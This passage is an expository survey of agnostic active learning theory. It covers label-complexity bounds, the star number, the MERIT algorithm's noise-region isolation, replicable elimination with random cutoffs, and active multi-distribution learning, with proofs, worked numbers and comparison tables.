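Ordinary problems come close to this limit. Suppose H contains the linear separators through the origin, the examples are uniformly distributed on the unit sphere in 100 dimensions, and ν = 0.05. Separators within distance 0.05 of h* tilt away from it by at most 9 degrees, but on about 88% of examples, at least one of them disagrees with h*. This makes θ about 17.6. The table compares the leading terms for ε = 0.005, omitting constants and logarithms.

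| | Leading term | Thresholds on uniform data | Linear separators in 100 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive learning | dν/ε² | 2,000 | 200,000 |
| Active learning, bound with θ | θdν²/ε² | 200 | 176,000 |
| Active learning, Hanneke's 2025 bound | dν²/ε² | 100 | 10,000 |

The older bound already guaranteed most of the possible saving in labels for thresholds, but only 12% for the linear separators, compared with 95% under the new bound.

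### The star number

The value of θ depends on the distribution and on h*, neither of which the learner knows. Hanneke and Liu Yang introduced the star number in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* to describe the worst case for a class. It is the largest number s for which there are s examples and a classifier h₀ in H such that, for each example, some classifier in H disagrees with h₀ on that example and agrees with h₀ on the other s − 1. If such sets can be arbitrarily large, the star number is infinite.

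For thresholds on a line, s = 2. If the threshold of h₀ lies between two examples, moving it past either one changes only that example's label. With three examples, at least two lie on the same side of the threshold, so moving it past the farther one also changes the label of the nearer one.

Intervals have an infinite star number. If h₀ is an interval that contains none of the examples in a finite set of any size, a short interval around any one example disagrees with h₀ on that example alone. Straight lines in the plane also have an infinite star number, since a line can cut off any single point from a set of points on a circle. The VC dimensions of these two classes are only 2 and 3, so a class with a small VC dimension can still have an infinite star number.

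Hanneke and Yang showed that almost all the factors in earlier analyses, including θ, have the star number s as their worst-case value. The lower bound for θ is easy to check. If the s examples are equally likely and h₀ is the target, each of the other classifiers is within distance 1/s of h₀, but together they disagree with it on all s examples, so θ is at least s. For intervals, θ can therefore reach its limit of 1/ν, and the older bound then does not show any reduction in labels.

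### A leading term without θ

Hanneke proved that, for every hypothesis class, the leading term of the optimal label complexity is smaller than the passive sample size by a factor proportional to ν. The passive sample size is of order dν/ε², so the leading term is of order dν²/ε². This matches the lower bound, so no other algorithm can improve the leading term by more than a constant factor. The leading term does not depend on θ or the star number.

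The saving is the same at every target accuracy ε. If the constants are equal, it is a factor of about 20 for ν = 0.05 and 100 for ν = 0.01. A saving that grows as ε shrinks requires further assumptions about the noise, such as the Tsybakov condition.

The word "always" in the paper's title applies only to the leading term, and the other terms cannot be small for every class. Suppose the labels have no noise, and the target is an interval of probability 2ε in one of 1/(2ε) non-overlapping positions. A classifier that misses the interval has an error of at least 2ε, so the learner has to find it. Each label gives information about only one position, so any learner needs on the order of 1/ε labels. A passive learner needs about the same number, apart from a logarithmic factor.

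Noise elsewhere does not make this search easier, so a bound that covers intervals must include a term of at least order 1/ε. This term is larger than dν²/ε² when ε is above dν². For intervals with ν = 0.05, both terms equal 200 at ε = 0.005, and the advantage in the leading term matters only for smaller ε.

### Isolating the regions that make comparisons expensive

*Optimal Learning under Tsybakov Noise* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) describes the strategy behind the 2025 result as adaptively isolating high-variance regions while gradually pruning the hypothesis class.

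The relevant variance is that of the difference between two classifiers' errors, which is at most the probability ρ that they disagree. Suppose two classifiers' error rates differ by at most 0.001. Comparing them to a given precision takes about 50 times as many random examples if they disagree on 10% of all examples as it does if they disagree on 0.2%. Comparisons therefore need the most examples when the classifiers are almost equally good but disagree often.

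The published algorithm has to estimate errors from labels, but a simplified scheme in which the learner knows all errors exactly shows how isolating such disagreements can save a factor of ν. Let Δ be the region the learner has set aside, initially empty, and let m be the lowest probability with which any classifier in H errs on an example outside Δ. The learner looks for two classifiers f and g whose probabilities of such an error are within γ of m and which disagree outside Δ on a region A of probability ρ > 4γ. If it finds them, it adds A to Δ.

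- On every example in A, exactly one of f and g is wrong, so their errors there add up to ρ.
- Outside both Δ and A, f and g agree, so they have the same error q there.
- Since both are within γ of m, 2q + ρ ≤ 2m + 2γ.

Therefore q ≤ m + γ − ρ/2, which is less than m − ρ/4, so each move lowers m by more than a quarter of the probability it adds to Δ. Since m starts at ν and cannot fall below zero, the probability of Δ stays below 4ν for every hypothesis class and distribution.

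Inside Δ, an excess error of ε on the whole distribution corresponds to a precision of at least ε/(4ν), which takes on the order of dν²/ε² labels to reach. This is the leading term. Outside Δ, any two classifiers within γ of the best disagree on at most 4γ of all examples. Comparing them to precision γ takes on the order of d/γ labels, up to logarithms. When γ is close to ε, this part requires about d/ε labels, which is fewer than the part inside Δ requires once ε is below ν².

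The learner can set aside these regions only after ruling out classifiers with larger errors, and estimating errors to within a small γ takes many labels while large disagreements remain, so it makes sense to lower γ in stages.

In the finite class with a large θ, any two classifiers disagree on at most 0.2% of the distribution when there are 1,000 equally likely examples. With isolation, the learner therefore sets nothing aside when γ is 0.0005 or more, whereas A² would treat every example as disputed.

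However, this scheme may eliminate the target classifier h*, which has the lowest error overall, because another classifier may do better outside Δ. The learner can avoid this problem by using one classifier inside Δ and another outside. The best classifier in H for each part errs no more often there than h* does, so the combination has an error of at most ν. But the combination may not belong to H. To return a classifier from H, the learner needs one that does well on both parts, and in the agnostic setting even h* may not be close to the best on both.

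### MERIT: isolating noise in passive learning

Hanneke and colleagues applied isolation to a passive learning problem. Their algorithm, MERIT ("Massart" Error Regions Isolation under Tsybakov noise), assumes Tsybakov noise and that H contains the Bayes classifier. The Bayes classifier gives each example its more likely label, so h* has the lowest possible error on every region.

The passive rate with exponent 1/(2−α), where α comes from the Bernstein condition, goes back to a bound that Pascal Massart and Élodie Nédélec proved in 2006 for a learner that picks the classifier with the fewest mistakes. Their bound multiplies d/n by log(n/d), a factor missing from the best lower bound. For α = 1/2 and a million examples per unit of VC dimension, the factor raises the bound almost sixfold. Whether a learner could avoid it was an open question for twenty years, until MERIT matched the lower bound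 up to a constant that depends on the noise.

#### Where the logarithm comes from

The proof uses a form of uniform convergence for differences in error within a region. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every f and g in H, the difference between their errors in a region Δ deviates from its true value by at most order

√( (ρ/n)·(d·log(P(Δ)/ρ) + log(1/δ)) ),

apart from a smaller term. Here P(Δ) is the probability of the region, and ρ is the probability that an example falls in Δ and f and g disagree about it.

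The logarithm grows with the ratio of the region's size to the size of the disagreement. If f and g disagree on 0.1% of all examples and Δ is the whole distribution, the logarithm is about 6.9. If Δ has a probability of only 0.4%, it is about 1.4. A learner therefore loses much less if it can confine its comparisons to small regions.

#### Pruning and extraction

MERIT runs for T rounds, where T is log₂ log₂(n/d), rounded up, plus 1. With a million examples per unit of VC dimension, this gives only six rounds. Let Δ_t be the region that MERIT sets aside in round t, with Δ_0 containing all examples. Round t works as follows:

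1. On n_t fresh labelled examples, find the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes inside Δ_(t−1). Keep every classifier in H whose mistakes there, as a share of the whole sample, exceed this minimum by at most γ_t.
2. On another fresh sample, look for two of these classifiers that disagree inside Δ_(t−1) on at least a fraction β_t·γ_t of the sample. If there are any, move their region of disagreement into Δ_t. Repeat with fresh examples, ignoring the part already moved, until no such pair remains.
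3. On a separate sample of n examples, compare the remaining classifiers on the part of Δ_(t−1) that is not in Δ_t. Those whose error is close enough to the lowest pass the test for this part.

After the last round, MERIT runs a similar test on Δ_T for all classifiers in H, then returns any classifier that has passed every test. Each round starts pruning again from all of H, so a classifier that fails in one round can still help identify noisy regions in a later one, although MERIT can no longer return it.

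The sample size n_t is 2^(t−T)·n, so it doubles from round to round. The other two parameters are

β_t = 2^(t−T) · ( n_t/(d + log(1/δ)) )^((1−α)/(2−α))

and

γ_t = C·( (d/n_t)·log( (n_t/(d + log(1/δ)))^(α/(2−α)) · β_(t−1)^(−α/(1−α)) ) + (1/n_t)·log(2/δ_t) )^(1/(2−α)),

where C depends on the noise parameters and δ_t is the failure probability for the round. In the first round, the factor containing β_0 is 1. In later rounds it stands for the probability of Δ_(t−1), so the pruning threshold falls both because the sample grows and because the region shrinks. For α = 1/2 and n/d = 1,000,000, without C and the terms for δ, γ_t falls from about 0.003 to 0.0001 over the six rounds, while β_t rises from about 1 to 100.

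Hanneke and colleagues explain that step 2 compares pairs because if h* is among the remaining classifiers and no two of them are far apart, then all of them are close to h*. Measuring how far each classifier is from the one with the fewest mistakes, a more obvious method, would not show how far each is from h*, because that classifier may itself be far from h* in a noisy region.

#### Why the noisy regions are small

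When MERIT extracts a pair f and g, their errors are almost equal although they often disagree. On the region A where they disagree, exactly one of them is wrong, so their average error rate there is one half. Elsewhere neither does better than h*. If both are within γ_t of h* and A has probability at least β_t·γ_t, the error rate of h* on A is therefore at least

1/2 − 1/β_t.

For β_t = 100 this is 49%, so the labels in A are close to coin flips. Tsybakov noise limits how common such examples can be. Up to a constant, the probability of Δ_t is at most β_t^(−α/(1−α)), which is 1% for β_t = 100 and α = 1/2.

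This also limits the number of extractions. Every pair adds at least about β_t·γ_t/2 to the probability of Δ_t, so the step must end. Step 2 needs no labels because it only measures how often classifiers disagree.

#### Why the target classifier passes every test

The proof that h* survives pruning is by induction on the rounds. Suppose the bound on the probability of Δ_(t−1) holds, and let ĥ be the classifier with the fewest mistakes in Δ_(t−1).

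- By a version of the Massart–Nédélec bound for a single region, the excess error of ĥ on Δ_(t−1) is at most of order γ_t.
- By the Bernstein condition, ĥ and h* then disagree there with probability at most of order γ_t^α.
- Uniform convergence limits the deviation of their measured difference to order √(γ_t^α · γ_t^(2−α)), because γ_t^(2−α) is, up to a constant, the remaining factor in the bound. This product simplifies to γ_t.
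- The true error of h* is no higher than that of ĥ, so its measured error exceeds that of ĥ by at most order γ_t.

The constant C makes the pruning threshold large enough to allow for this difference. The tests in step 3 keep h* for a similar reason. Every remaining classifier is close to h* on that part, so uniform convergence tightly bounds the deviation.

As in the other algorithms, h* survives only with high probability. MERIT allows round t a failure probability of δ_t = (δ/5)^(T+1−t). With δ = 0.05, this is 0.01 in the last round and 0.0001 in the one before it. These probabilities and those allowed for the final tests add up to less than δ.

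The survival of h* matters more here than for a learner that may combine classifiers. Each test alone leaves at least one classifier, but different tests might leave different ones. MERIT can always return a member of H because h* passes every test.

#### How the logarithm disappears

In the first part, outside Δ_1, the noise is low. The excess error there is of order (β_1·d/n)·log(n/d), and β_1 is small enough to cancel the large logarithm. The last region, Δ_T, contains the noisiest examples, but its probability is so small that an ordinary agnostic bound of order √(d·P(Δ_T)/n) is enough. In the regions between, the contributions to the bound shrink roughly geometrically from the later rounds to the earlier ones, so their sum is only a constant times the target error.

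The result is mainly of theoretical interest. To ensure that the samples for step 2 are large enough, the proof requires n to be at least on the order of

(d + log(1/δ)) · (4(2−α)/(1−α))^(8(2−α)/(1−α)).

For α = 1/2, the second factor is about 8 × 10²⁵. The six-round example and any real dataset are far smaller than this. A better proof might lower the requirement, but the improved rate currently provides no guarantee at practical sample sizes.

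### What remains unsettled

Step 2 of MERIT searches all pairs of remaining classifiers, which is impractical for large classes. Hanneke and colleagues ask whether some version could work for every class with an efficient number of calls to a training subroutine, as DHM does. For linear separators, Ilias Diakonikolas and colleagues found a polynomial-time algorithm under Tsybakov noise in 2021, but it is not known whether a polynomial-time algorithm can reach the optimal error.

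Unlike RobustCAL, MERIT also takes the noise parameters as inputs, so it may lose h* if they are wrong. Both MERIT and the 2025 active learner also need δ in advance, so their guarantees do not directly bound the average excess error. Removing these inputs is an open problem for MERIT.

The isolation method cannot be applied unchanged to agnostic passive learning, where no learner that must return a member of H can achieve the optimal leading term in general. An algorithm published in 2024 achieved that term by returning classifiers from outside H, but its lower-order term was too large. Hanneke and colleagues suggested that isolating several noise regions might reduce the lower-order term.

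*An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (2026) has since settled the passive problem up to constants for every fixed ν. The optimal excess error after n examples is of order

√( ν·(d + log(1/δ))/n ) + (d + log(1/δ))/n.

The passive figure dν/ε² in the comparison above is the best possible up to a constant, but a learner that simply picks the classifier with the fewest mistakes may need more labels. The known bound for that learner has an extra factor of √log(1/ν) in the part of the first term that depends on d, and log(n/d) in the same part of the second. For active learning, Hanneke's 2025 theorem gives the number of labels up to a constant only in the leading term.

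The lower bound of order 1/ε² can also apply when labels follow a fixed rule outside H, but if the number of examples is finite, the learner needs to request each label at most once. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026) studies passive learning with such labels and proposes active learning as a next step. Its analysis of classes with only two classifiers suggests that active learning may have a significant advantage in this setting.

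## Replicable elimination: the same result on fresh data

The guarantees so far bound the error of the returned classifier but don't determine which classifier is returned. Two research teams can run the same algorithm, each on fresh data, both come within ε of the lowest error, and still report different classifiers. A replicable algorithm returns the same classifier on both datasets with high probability. Replicability requires a different elimination rule, which still has to keep h*.

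Impagliazzo, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducibility in Learning*, introduced the definition. An algorithm A is ρ-replicable if, for every distribution,

Pr( A(S₁; b) = A(S₂; b) ) ≥ 1 − ρ,

where S₁ and S₂ are independent samples and b stands for the algorithm's internal random numbers, which both runs share. One team can publish b along with its method, and another can then check the result with its own data. Impagliazzo and colleagues originally called this property reproducibility, a word that *Replicability and stability in learning* (2023) reserves for repeating an analysis on the same data.

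### How a fixed cutoff separates two runs

Suppose a learner eliminates every classifier whose empirical error exceeds 0.06, and one classifier has a true error of exactly 0.06. Its empirical error falls below the cutoff in about half of all runs, so two independent runs treat it differently about half the time. More labels bring its empirical error closer to 0.06 but do not make it fall consistently on the same side. The 2γ rule has the same weakness, and its cutoff also changes with the lowest empirical error in the sample. These differences do not reduce accuracy, but runs that keep different classifiers may also return different ones.

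A random cutoff makes such borderline cases rare. Suppose the learner estimates errors to within 0.001 and draws the cutoff uniformly from a range of width 0.0625, using the same cutoff in both runs. The two estimates of a classifier's error then differ by at most 0.002, and only a cutoff between them can lead one run to eliminate the classifier and the other to keep it. This has probability at most 0.002/0.0625, or 3.2%. In general, if the estimates are accurate to within γ and the range has width w, the probability is at most 2γ/w.

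The runs have to share their random numbers. If an algorithm uses none and must decide whether a coin favors heads or tails, its probability of answering "heads" rises continuously from near 0 to near 1 as the coin's bias moves from clear tails to clear heads. For some coin in between, that probability is one half, and two runs disagree half the time. A shared random number varies the bias at which the answer switches, so that this point rarely lies close to the bias of the coin being tested. *Approximate Replicability in Learning* (Hopkins, Impagliazzo and Ye, 2025) shows that even several weaker versions of replicability need shared randomness.

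### ReplicA²

Hira, Kau and Sorrell (2024), in *The Cost of Replicability in Active Learning*, combined a random cutoff with the rounds of A². Their agnostic algorithm, ReplicA², works for a finite class of N classifiers and takes θ and ν as inputs. As before, R is the region of disagreement, Δ is its probability, and err_R(h) is the error of h on R. The algorithm draws one number c at random between 1/(16θ) and 3/(16θ) and uses it throughout. While Δ is at least 8θν, it repeats these steps:

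1. Request labels for random examples from R, enough to estimate err_R(h) to within 1/(16θ) or better for every h in V.
2. Remove every classifier whose estimated error on R exceeds c + ν/Δ.
3. Determine the new R and Δ from unlabelled examples.

After a last round with a finer cutoff, the algorithm puts the classifiers in a random order shared by both runs and returns the first one still in V.

The term ν/Δ allows for the mistakes of h*, which may all lie inside R, and it grows as R shrinks. Because the algorithm takes ν as input, it can compare each classifier's error with a preset threshold instead of with the lowest error in the sample.

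### Survival and halving side by side

The cutoff has to separate h* from every classifier at distance Δ/(2θ) or more. The table follows both through one round.

| | Target classifier h* | Classifier at distance Δ/(2θ) or more |
|---|---|---|
| True error on R | at most ν/Δ | at least 1/(2θ) − ν/Δ |
| Estimated error on R | at most ν/Δ + 1/(16θ) | at least 7/(16θ) − ν/Δ |
| Cutoff c + ν/Δ | above ν/Δ + 1/(16θ) | below ν/Δ + 3/(16θ) |
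| Result | survives | removed if ν/Δ ≤ 1/(8θ) |

The middle column shows the proof that h* survives. The estimated error of h* is below even the lowest possible cutoff, whatever the size of R. The proof requires an accurate estimate only for h*.

The right column gives the proof that R shrinks. As in the analysis of A², a distant classifier disagrees with h* on at least a fraction 1/(2θ) of R, which gives the first entry. Its estimated error then exceeds even the highest cutoff as long as ν/Δ ≤ 1/(8θ), which is the loop condition Δ ≥ 8θν. Only classifiers within Δ/(2θ) of h* remain, so R at least halves, as in A².

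For thresholds with θ = 2 and ν = 0.001, the first round has Δ = 1 and a cutoff between 0.032 and 0.095. The estimated error of h* is at most 0.032, and that of a distant classifier is at least 0.218. When Δ has fallen to 0.016, the cutoff lies between 0.094 and 0.156, and a distant classifier may have an estimated error as low as 0.156. For smaller Δ, distant classifiers could survive a high cutoff, so halving is no longer guaranteed.

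Wrong inputs also affect the two proofs differently. If the supplied ν is too low, the cutoff may fall below the estimated error of h*, eliminating h*. If the supplied θ is too low, h* still survives, but R may stop shrinking and the loop may never end.

Since Δ is at most 1 at the start and at least halves each time, it is at most 2^(−r) after r rounds. Another round can begin only if 2^(−r) ≥ 8θν, so the loop runs for at most

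1 + log₂(1/(8θν))

rounds, which is of order log(1/(θν)). In the example, this gives six rounds. With ν = 0 the loop would never end, so Hira and colleagues provide a separate algorithm for the realizable setting, RepliCAL, which stops shrinking R once Δ is below ε.

### The last round

When Δ has fallen below 8θν, the level ν/Δ is too loose, because the mistakes of h* may all lie outside R, and a classifier that errs on R at rate ν/Δ would then pass with an excess error of ν. The last round therefore sets its cutoff relative to the lowest estimated error in V, as the 2γ rule does. The algorithm estimates each classifier's error on R to within ε/(6Δ) and keeps those whose estimates are at most c′ above the lowest, where c′ lies between ε/(3Δ) and 2ε/(3Δ).

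Because h* is the best classifier in V on R and each of the two estimates is off by at most ε/(6Δ), the estimated error of h* is at most ε/(3Δ) above the lowest, so h* survives again. A classifier with excess error ε or more has an error rate on R at least ε/Δ higher than that of h*. Its estimated error is therefore at least 2ε/(3Δ) above the lowest, and the algorithm removes it. Every survivor thus has excess error below ε. Since Δ is below 8θν, estimating error rates to within ε/(48θν) is always enough, and this takes on the order of θ²ν²/ε² labels, as in A².

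### Why two runs agree

Two runs use different examples, so their regions of disagreement may differ in every round. Hira and colleagues need only the final sets of survivors to match. Multiplying the cutoff c′ by Δ gives a limit on excess error over the whole distribution. This limit is the same in both runs because c′ has the same relative position in its range as c had in its own. If c was in the middle of its range, both runs keep roughly the classifiers with excess error up to ε/2.

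A classifier within this limit must also survive the earlier rounds. If ε is below ν, as the proof assumes, the classifier's true error on R is at least 1/(48θ) below the cutoff in each of those rounds.

Each run returns its first surviving classifier in the shared random order, so the two runs can agree even when their survivors differ. The results differ exactly when the first classifier in the order that survived in at least one run survived in only one. The chance of this is the number of classifiers that survived in only one run, divided by the number that survived in at least one. If one run keeps 40 classifiers and the other keeps the same 40 plus one more, the chance is 1/41. With a 3.2% chance that the runs treat the extra classifier differently, the overall chance of different results is below 0.1%, provided the estimates are accurate.

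In a large class, many classifiers may lie close to any given cutoff. For both runs to make the same decision about all N classifiers, the simple bound 2γ/w would require an accuracy proportional to 1/N, and so a number of labels proportional to N². *Stability is Stable* (Bun, Gaboardi and colleagues, 2023) gives an argument for passive learning that needs far fewer labels and requires only that most of the survivors be the same in both runs. Hira and colleagues adapted this argument.

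Bun and colleagues divide the cutoff range into narrow intervals and place the cutoff in the middle of a random one. An interval is bad if the number of classifiers in it is more than ρ/30 times the number below it. It is also bad if, for some j, the j-th interval above it contains at least e^j times that number. Each bad interval accounts for a factor of at least 1 + ρ/30 in the number of classifiers, which cannot exceed N, so there are at most about 30·ln(N)/ρ bad intervals. If the range has on the order of ln(N)/ρ² intervals, a random one is bad with probability at most ρ/8. If the chosen interval is good and the estimates are accurate to about its width, the two sets of survivors are nearly identical.

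### What replicability costs

Narrow intervals need many labels, because the number of labels grows with the inverse square of the width. This is the source of the term log²N/ρ⁴ in the label bound of ReplicA²:

θ²·(log(1/(θν)) + ν²/ε²)·( log(N/δ) + log²N·log(1/ρ)·log⁴(1/(θν))/ρ⁴ ),

up to smaller factors. With only log(N/δ) in the last bracket, this would be essentially the bound for A². Everything else in that bracket is the price of replicability. The fourth power of log(1/(θν)) appears because the proof divides ρ among the rounds.

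The constants make the required number of labels very large. For N = 1,000, θ = 2 and a failure probability of 0.05, halving requires an accuracy of 1/(16θ), which takes about 5,400 labels per round. That accuracy gives no protection against a split, because it makes 2γ/w exactly 1. For ρ = 0.1, the proof requires about 166,000 intervals, each 0.0000004 wide, and on the order of 10 trillion labels per round. The bound requires this precision in every round, although the margin of 1/(48θ) suggests that only the last round needs it.

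A further step reduces 1/ρ⁴ to 1/ρ², apart from logarithms. The learner runs the algorithm at a fixed level of 0.01 with several different sets of random numbers, each on many fresh samples. Very probably, at least one set gives the same classifier on at least 90% of its samples. The learner then looks for classifiers that come up more often than a cutoff, again chosen at random. Because running at level 0.01 already takes a lot of data, this step helps only when ρ is below a few millionths, if the other constants are equal.

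The table compares the leading terms with this step included, leaving out δ and logarithms of 1/ρ.

| | Ordinary | Replicable |
|---|---|---|
| Passive learning | log N/ε² | log²N/(ρ²ε²) |
| Active learning (A² and ReplicA²) | θ²·(log(1/(θν)) + ν²/ε²)·log N | θ²·(log(1/(θν)) + ν²/ε²)·log²N·log⁴(1/(θν))/ρ² |

Replicability multiplies both bounds by log N/ρ², and the active one also by log⁴(1/(θν)). For θ = 2, ν = 0.01 and ε = 0.001, the ordinary active bound is about 2,400 times lower than the passive one, but the replicable active bound is only about 10 times lower. This comparison may still overstate ReplicA²'s advantage, because the passive bound does not shrink when ν is small. If a replicable passive learner's bound could be multiplied by ν, as an ordinary one's can, it would be lower than the active one at these values.

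Hira and colleagues expect their bound to be nearly tight because of separate lower bounds for replicable passive learning and ordinary active learning. The factor 1/ρ² is unavoidable. Kääriäinen's lower bound is based on the problem of telling apart two coins with opposite biases of size β. Impagliazzo and colleagues prove that a replicable algorithm needs on the order of 1/(β²ρ²) tosses to do this, rather than 1/β², so a replicable active learner needs on the order of ν²/(ε²ρ²) labels. For ν = 0.1, ε = 0.01 and ρ = 0.05, this raises the 1,600 labels in the earlier example to 640,000.

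The square of log N is also necessary in agnostic passive learning. Bun and colleagues prove that, for any class of large VC dimension d, a replicable passive learner needs on the order of d² labels, up to logarithmic factors, even at a fixed accuracy. The exponent of log N is still unknown in the realizable setting. Larsen, Mathiasen and colleagues (2026) constructed classes for which a replicable passive learner needs nearly (log N)^(3/2)/ε labels in *The Sample Complexity of Replicable Realizable PAC Learning*, while the best known general upper bound has a log²N factor.

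### Infinite classes

Some infinite classes cannot be learned replicably, however many labels the learner gets. Hopkins and colleagues point out that the class of all thresholds on a line is one of them, although its VC dimension is 1. Replicable learning requires a finite Littlestone dimension, and that of thresholds is infinite. The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes that a sequence of examples can force on a learner who must predict each label before seeing it, when some classifier in H is always right. ReplicA² covers only finite classes, and Hira and colleagues leave infinite classes with finite Littlestone dimension to future work.

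The two runs can get around the obstacle by sharing some unlabelled examples as well as random numbers. Hopkins and colleagues prove that on the order of d/ε shared examples are then enough for any class of VC dimension d. A passive learner also needs on the order of d²/(ρ²ε²) labels, however many unlabelled examples it has. Both figures omit logarithmic factors.

Another is to require only that the two runs agree, with probability at least 1 − ρ, about any one example fixed in advance. Hopkins and colleagues call this pointwise replicability. Guangjian Zhang (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Pointwise Replicable Agnostic Learning*, proved that when the possible examples are finite or countable in number, the best passive learner needs on the order of

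d/(ρ²ε²) + log(1/δ)/ε²

labels. The dependence on d is now linear, and replicability no longer multiplies the cost of a small δ. But the two classifiers may still differ somewhere, and the learner may return one from outside H.

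## Finding one classifier for several data distributions

The guarantees so far apply to a single distribution D. A classifier with low error on D can still do badly on a small part of the population. For example, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Agnostic Multi-Group Active Learning*, note that cancer detection models with good overall accuracy often miss rare subtypes. In multi-distribution learning, each group has its own distribution, and the learner looks for one classifier that does well on all of them.

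Let D₁, …, D_k be the distributions and err_i(h) the error of h on D_i. The worst-case error of h is the largest of these k errors. In this section, h* is the classifier in H with the lowest worst-case error, and ν is that error. The learner can draw unlabelled examples from any of the distributions and choose which ones to have labelled. It must return a classifier with worst-case error at most ν + ε. Training a separate classifier for each distribution would not work, because nobody knows which distribution a new example comes from when the classifier is in use.

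### Shared errors no longer cancel

A² can ignore examples on which all surviving classifiers agree, because their errors there cancel when it compares two of them. This also holds within each distribution when there are several. But two classifiers may have their highest error rates on different distributions, and the error they share on one does not cancel the error they share on the other.

Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning*, illustrate this with two classifiers and two distributions. With numbers filled in, the example is as follows:

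- On D₁, h₁ is always right and h₂ errs on 10% of the examples.
- On D₂, they disagree on 5% of the examples, and h₂ is right on all of these. They agree on the rest, where both make the same mistakes, on a fraction s of all examples from D₂.

If s = 0.02, the worst-case error is 0.07 for h₁ and 0.10 for h₂, so h₁ is the target. If s = 0.08, the worst-case error is 0.13 for h₁ and 0.10 for h₂, so h₂ is the target. The labels in the region of disagreement are the same in both cases, so the learner cannot determine which classifier is better from those labels, however many it sees. A learner that ignores s would compare 0.05 with 0.10 and discard h₂, even when h₂ is the target.

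The problem comes from taking the maximum. If the goal were a low average error over D₁ and D₂, h₁ would be better by 0.025 for every value of s.

Ignoring the shared error can be costly. In Rittler and Chaudhuri's example, the region of disagreement contains half of each distribution. Within it, a classifier h errs on 1/4 of the examples from D₁ and 1/3 of those from D₂, while h′ errs on 0.34 and 0. Judged by the higher of the two rates, h looks slightly better. But outside the region, both err on half of the examples from D₂ and on none from D₁, so the worst-case error is 0.42 for h and 0.25 for h′. (The example defines the region as the examples on which h and h′ disagree, but their error rates there would then have to add up to 1. The numbers are possible if other surviving classifiers also contribute to the region.)

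### Estimating the shared error once per distribution

Rittler and Chaudhuri's algorithm also requests some labels outside the region of disagreement R. For each distribution, it estimates the error of a surviving classifier h as

P_i(R)·êrr_R(h) + (1 − P_i(R))·êrr_out(g),

where P_i(R) is the probability of R under D_i, and g is any one survivor. The same g works for every h because all survivors make the same mistakes outside R. Estimating the second part is therefore like estimating the bias of a single coin. It takes on the order of 1/ε² labels per distribution, however rich H is. The first part still needs uniform convergence over the class, but as in A², the estimate can be rougher as R shrinks.

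Suppose these estimates are within γ of the true errors for every survivor and every distribution. The estimated worst-case errors are then also within γ of the true ones, because the largest of k numbers can't change by more than the largest change among them. The 2γ rule therefore works with worst-case errors in place of ordinary ones. By the same inequalities, h* survives and every survivor has a worst-case error of at most ν + 4γ.

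So simultaneous error bounds protect h* as before, as long as they cover all k distributions as well as all classifiers. But the learner can no longer ignore the region where the survivors agree, and this adds a term to the label bound. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the algorithm needs about

kdθ²·(ν²/ε² + 1) + k/ε²

labels, where θ is the largest disagreement coefficient among the k distributions. The last term pays for the shared errors.

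Another method needs fewer labels if H contains a perfect classifier for each distribution, though not necessarily the same one for all. Rittler and Chaudhuri run CAL on each distribution separately and use the resulting classifiers to label fresh examples. They then choose the classifier in H with the lowest worst-case error on these artificial labels. This takes about kdθ·log(1/ε) labels. With noise, however, the artificial labels don't show where the classifiers that produced them were wrong, so the method underestimates the error of any classifier that makes the same mistakes. Its guarantee then weakens from ν + ε to 3ν + ε.

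### When there is little noise

Zhang and Zhou's first algorithm assumes that ν is at most ε/100. Since h* is among the survivors, their shared error is at most ν on every distribution, which is too small to affect the choice by more than ε. The algorithm can therefore go back to requesting labels only inside R. In the n-th round, with target ε_n = 2^(−n), it does the following:

1. Draw examples from the k distributions, request labels inside R, and infer the label on which the survivors agree outside R.
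2. From these examples, train a classifier h_n with error at most ε_n on every distribution.
3. Keep the survivors that disagree with h_n on at most 2ε_n of each distribution.

If h* has survived so far, it agrees with all inferred labels, so its error on this partly inferred data is at most ν, which is below ε_n. The error of h_n is also at most ε_n. Wherever h* and h_n disagree, one of them contradicts the label, so they disagree on at most 2ε_n of each distribution. Therefore h* survives again, and every remaining classifier disagrees with h* on at most 4ε_n of each distribution.

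Step 2 uses a passive method that Avrim Blum and colleagues introduced in 2017. The method first trains a classifier on an equal mixture of all k distributions. If the classifier's average error is ε_n/2, its error exceeds ε_n on at most half of the distributions. The method tests the classifier on each distribution, sets aside those on which the classifier does well, and repeats the process with the rest. It then combines the trained classifiers into one. Because this takes about log₂k training runs, the number of examples is of order (d + k)/ε_n instead of dk/ε_n, up to logarithmic factors.

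At most a fraction of order θε_n of these examples falls inside R, so each round needs on the order of θ(d + k) labels. The total is about

θ·(d + k)·log(1/ε).

With d = 50 and k = 10, d + k is 60, while dk is 500. A learner that must return a classifier from H cannot improve on the bound in general, except by logarithmic factors, because some problems require on the order of kθ labels and others require on the order of dθ.

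One could also run CAL on the mixture with a target of ε/k, since in the realizable setting an average error of ε/k guarantees an error of at most ε on every distribution. But Zhang and Zhou show that the disagreement coefficient of the mixture can be k times as large as that of any single distribution, which brings back the product dk.

### When noise is high compared with ε

For larger ν, Zhang and Zhou combine this algorithm with estimates of the shared errors:

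1. Run the low-noise algorithm with target 100ν, and keep every classifier within 200ν of the result on every distribution.
2. For each distribution, request labels for random examples on which the remaining classifiers agree, and store them.
3. Train a passive multi-distribution learner on the remaining classifiers. When it draws an example inside R, request the label. When it draws one outside R, give it a random stored example from the same distribution instead.

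Step 2 needs on the order of ν/ε² labels per distribution, while Rittler and Chaudhuri use 1/ε². The shared error is at most ν, so Bernstein's inequality gives a tighter bound than Hoeffding's. The bound has to hold for only k numbers, one per distribution, because all remaining classifiers have the same error outside R.

The replacement in step 3 changes each classifier's error by at most ε/4 on any distribution. The passive learner comes within ε/2 of the best remaining classifier on the modified data. Since h* is still available, the result has a worst-case error of at most

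ν + ε/4 + ε/2 + ε/4 = ν + ε.

The passive learner comes from *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2023). Zhang and Zhou changed its settings and tightened its bound for small ν. The table compares the leading terms for d = 50, k = 10, θ = 2, ν = 0.004 and ε = 0.0004, without constants and logarithms.

| | Leading terms | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Passive, Zhang and colleagues | (d + k)/ε² | 375 million |
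| Passive, tightened bound | (d + k)ν/ε² | 1.5 million |
| Active, Rittler and Chaudhuri | kdθ²ν²/ε² + k/ε² | 62.7 million |
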